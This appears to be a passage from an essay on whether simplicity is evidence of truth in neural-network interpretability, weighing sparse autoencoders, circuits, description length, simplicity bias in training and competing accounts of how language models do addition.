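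An example from their appendix raises a doubt about whether simplicity indicates truth. They consider the "straightforward explanation" of a network's output, a complete record of the calculations that produced it. This record is accurate, gives every causal step and, they note, amounts to a proof that the input leads to the output. They still do not consider it a good explanation, mainly because it compresses nothing. That is sensible, but nobody should be more confident in a short summary of the calculations than in the calculations themselves. Here simplicity makes an explanation usable without making it more probable. Simplicity could still indicate truth when the simple and complex accounts contradict each other, but that requires a separate argument.

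Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account. The table gives some of their judgements:

| Method | Gives causal mechanisms | Uses general laws | Other judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, which treats similar inputs or activations alike | Poor | Poor | Testable, with adjustable simplicity, but often inaccurate |
| Sparse autoencoders | Moderate | Poor | Tested on new data, but may be ad hoc |
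| Circuits | Good | Poor | Testable, but rarely connect one task with another |
| Compact proofs | Good | Moderate | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly |

These ratings apply to methods rather than particular explanations, so they would not help anyone choose between two circuits from the same search. A method that rewards simplicity can still produce a false account. The ratings do help show what researchers neglect. If two tasks share components, for example, a single account of both could make the results on each task informative about the other, as positing a single quasar did for the two images. Researchers who study one circuit at a time cannot gain this support.

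### Sparsity and description length

*Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation. The choice of measure matters for sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually count how many latents are active for each input, and prefer fewer. In 2024, Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed measuring the number of bits needed to describe the active latents instead.

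Suppose three autoencoders reconstruct the same billion or so training inputs equally well. To describe one input, a researcher has to name each active latent and give its strength. Naming one latent out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and each doubling of the dictionary adds one bit. Suppose also that giving a strength takes 4 bits and writing down each dictionary entry takes 8,000 bits.

| Autoencoder | Dictionary size | Active latents per input | Bits per input | Bits per input, including a share of the dictionary |
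|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 12 | 12 × 14 = 168 | 168 |
| Wide | 2²⁰ (about a million) | 10 | 10 × 24 = 240 | 248 |
| One entry per input | 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 1 | 1 × 34 = 34 | 8,034 |

Sparsity favours the wide autoencoder over the narrow one, but description length reverses that order. The third autoencoder, which has memorized the inputs, ranks first on sparsity and on the bits needed for the latents, but far behind the others if the description includes the dictionary. All of these measures are reasonable ways to make "simple" precise, and each ranks the autoencoders differently. Testing the autoencoders on new inputs would reveal the memorization, though it would measure accuracy rather than simplicity.

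According to *Evaluating Explanations*, switching to description length discouraged dictionaries that needlessly split one feature into many narrow ones, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and made the explanation unique. The first two are real advantages, because sparsity alone gives no reason to stop enlarging the dictionary. Uniqueness is a weaker advantage, because any rule that always selects one explanation provides it. The selected explanation is more likely to be true only if models tend to use features that are short to describe. The paper also reports that latents from autoencoders trained for reconstruction may have little effect on what the model does next.

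### Whether training favours simple mechanisms

John Norton and others who hold the local view would look to the facts about how training works for a reason to expect simplicity. Chris Mingard and colleagues offer one candidate in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They studied networks that learn functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and almost all have no pattern. Yet networks with suitable random weights are much more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one, and this bias is strong enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. Mingard and colleagues treated the bias as a prior, multiplied it by a likelihood for the training data, and accurately predicted which functions networks learn in ordinary training.

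This is better support for a preference for simplicity than most philosophers have been able to offer. The prior comes from measured frequencies, so someone who knows how a network was set up can use it as a doctor uses a clinic's records. But it is a prior over functions, meaning which output goes with each input, and rival mechanistic explanations usually agree about that. The probability that training produces a particular mechanism has two factors:

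P(mechanism) = P(function) × P(mechanism | function)

All the explanations of the XOR network concern the same function, so they share the first factor, which cancels when a researcher compares them. Only the second factor can favour one explanation over another, and Mingard and colleagues' result does not concern that factor.

The evidence about the second factor is mixed. The card-shuffling networks more often learned the representation that needs fewer neurons, which suggests that training favours smaller circuits, at least when the algorithm is otherwise the same. Arithmetic in language models seems to be evidence against this. Addition is so simple that a short program can compute it for numbers of any size, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models rely on a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Some neurons, for instance,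 respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. If a model has to add 36 and 47, one group of neurons might favour answers in the eighties and another might favour answers that end in 3. Together they select 83, though neither group could compute the sum alone.

A researcher who expected a simple function to have a simple mechanism would have given this account a low prior, because the collection of rules is complex even though each rule is simple. But training changes a network in small steps, and a rule that helps with some sums can improve the model before it has any general method. Nikankin and colleagues report that the rules were already the main source of correct answers early in training. Francis Crick's warning against relying on simplicity in biology may apply here too, since training, like natural selection, builds on what already exists.

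Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by rotation, much as the networks trained on modular addition do. This account may be compatible with the one based on rules of thumb, because neurons that implement the rules could take those positions as input. If the two accounts conflict, researchers can look at the models' mistakes. A model that relies on separate rules should fail most often on sums that few of its rules cover, while a model that uses rotation should tend to fail where its positions on the circles are imprecise. Mistakes that follow one of these patterns would favour that account, whichever of the two is simpler.
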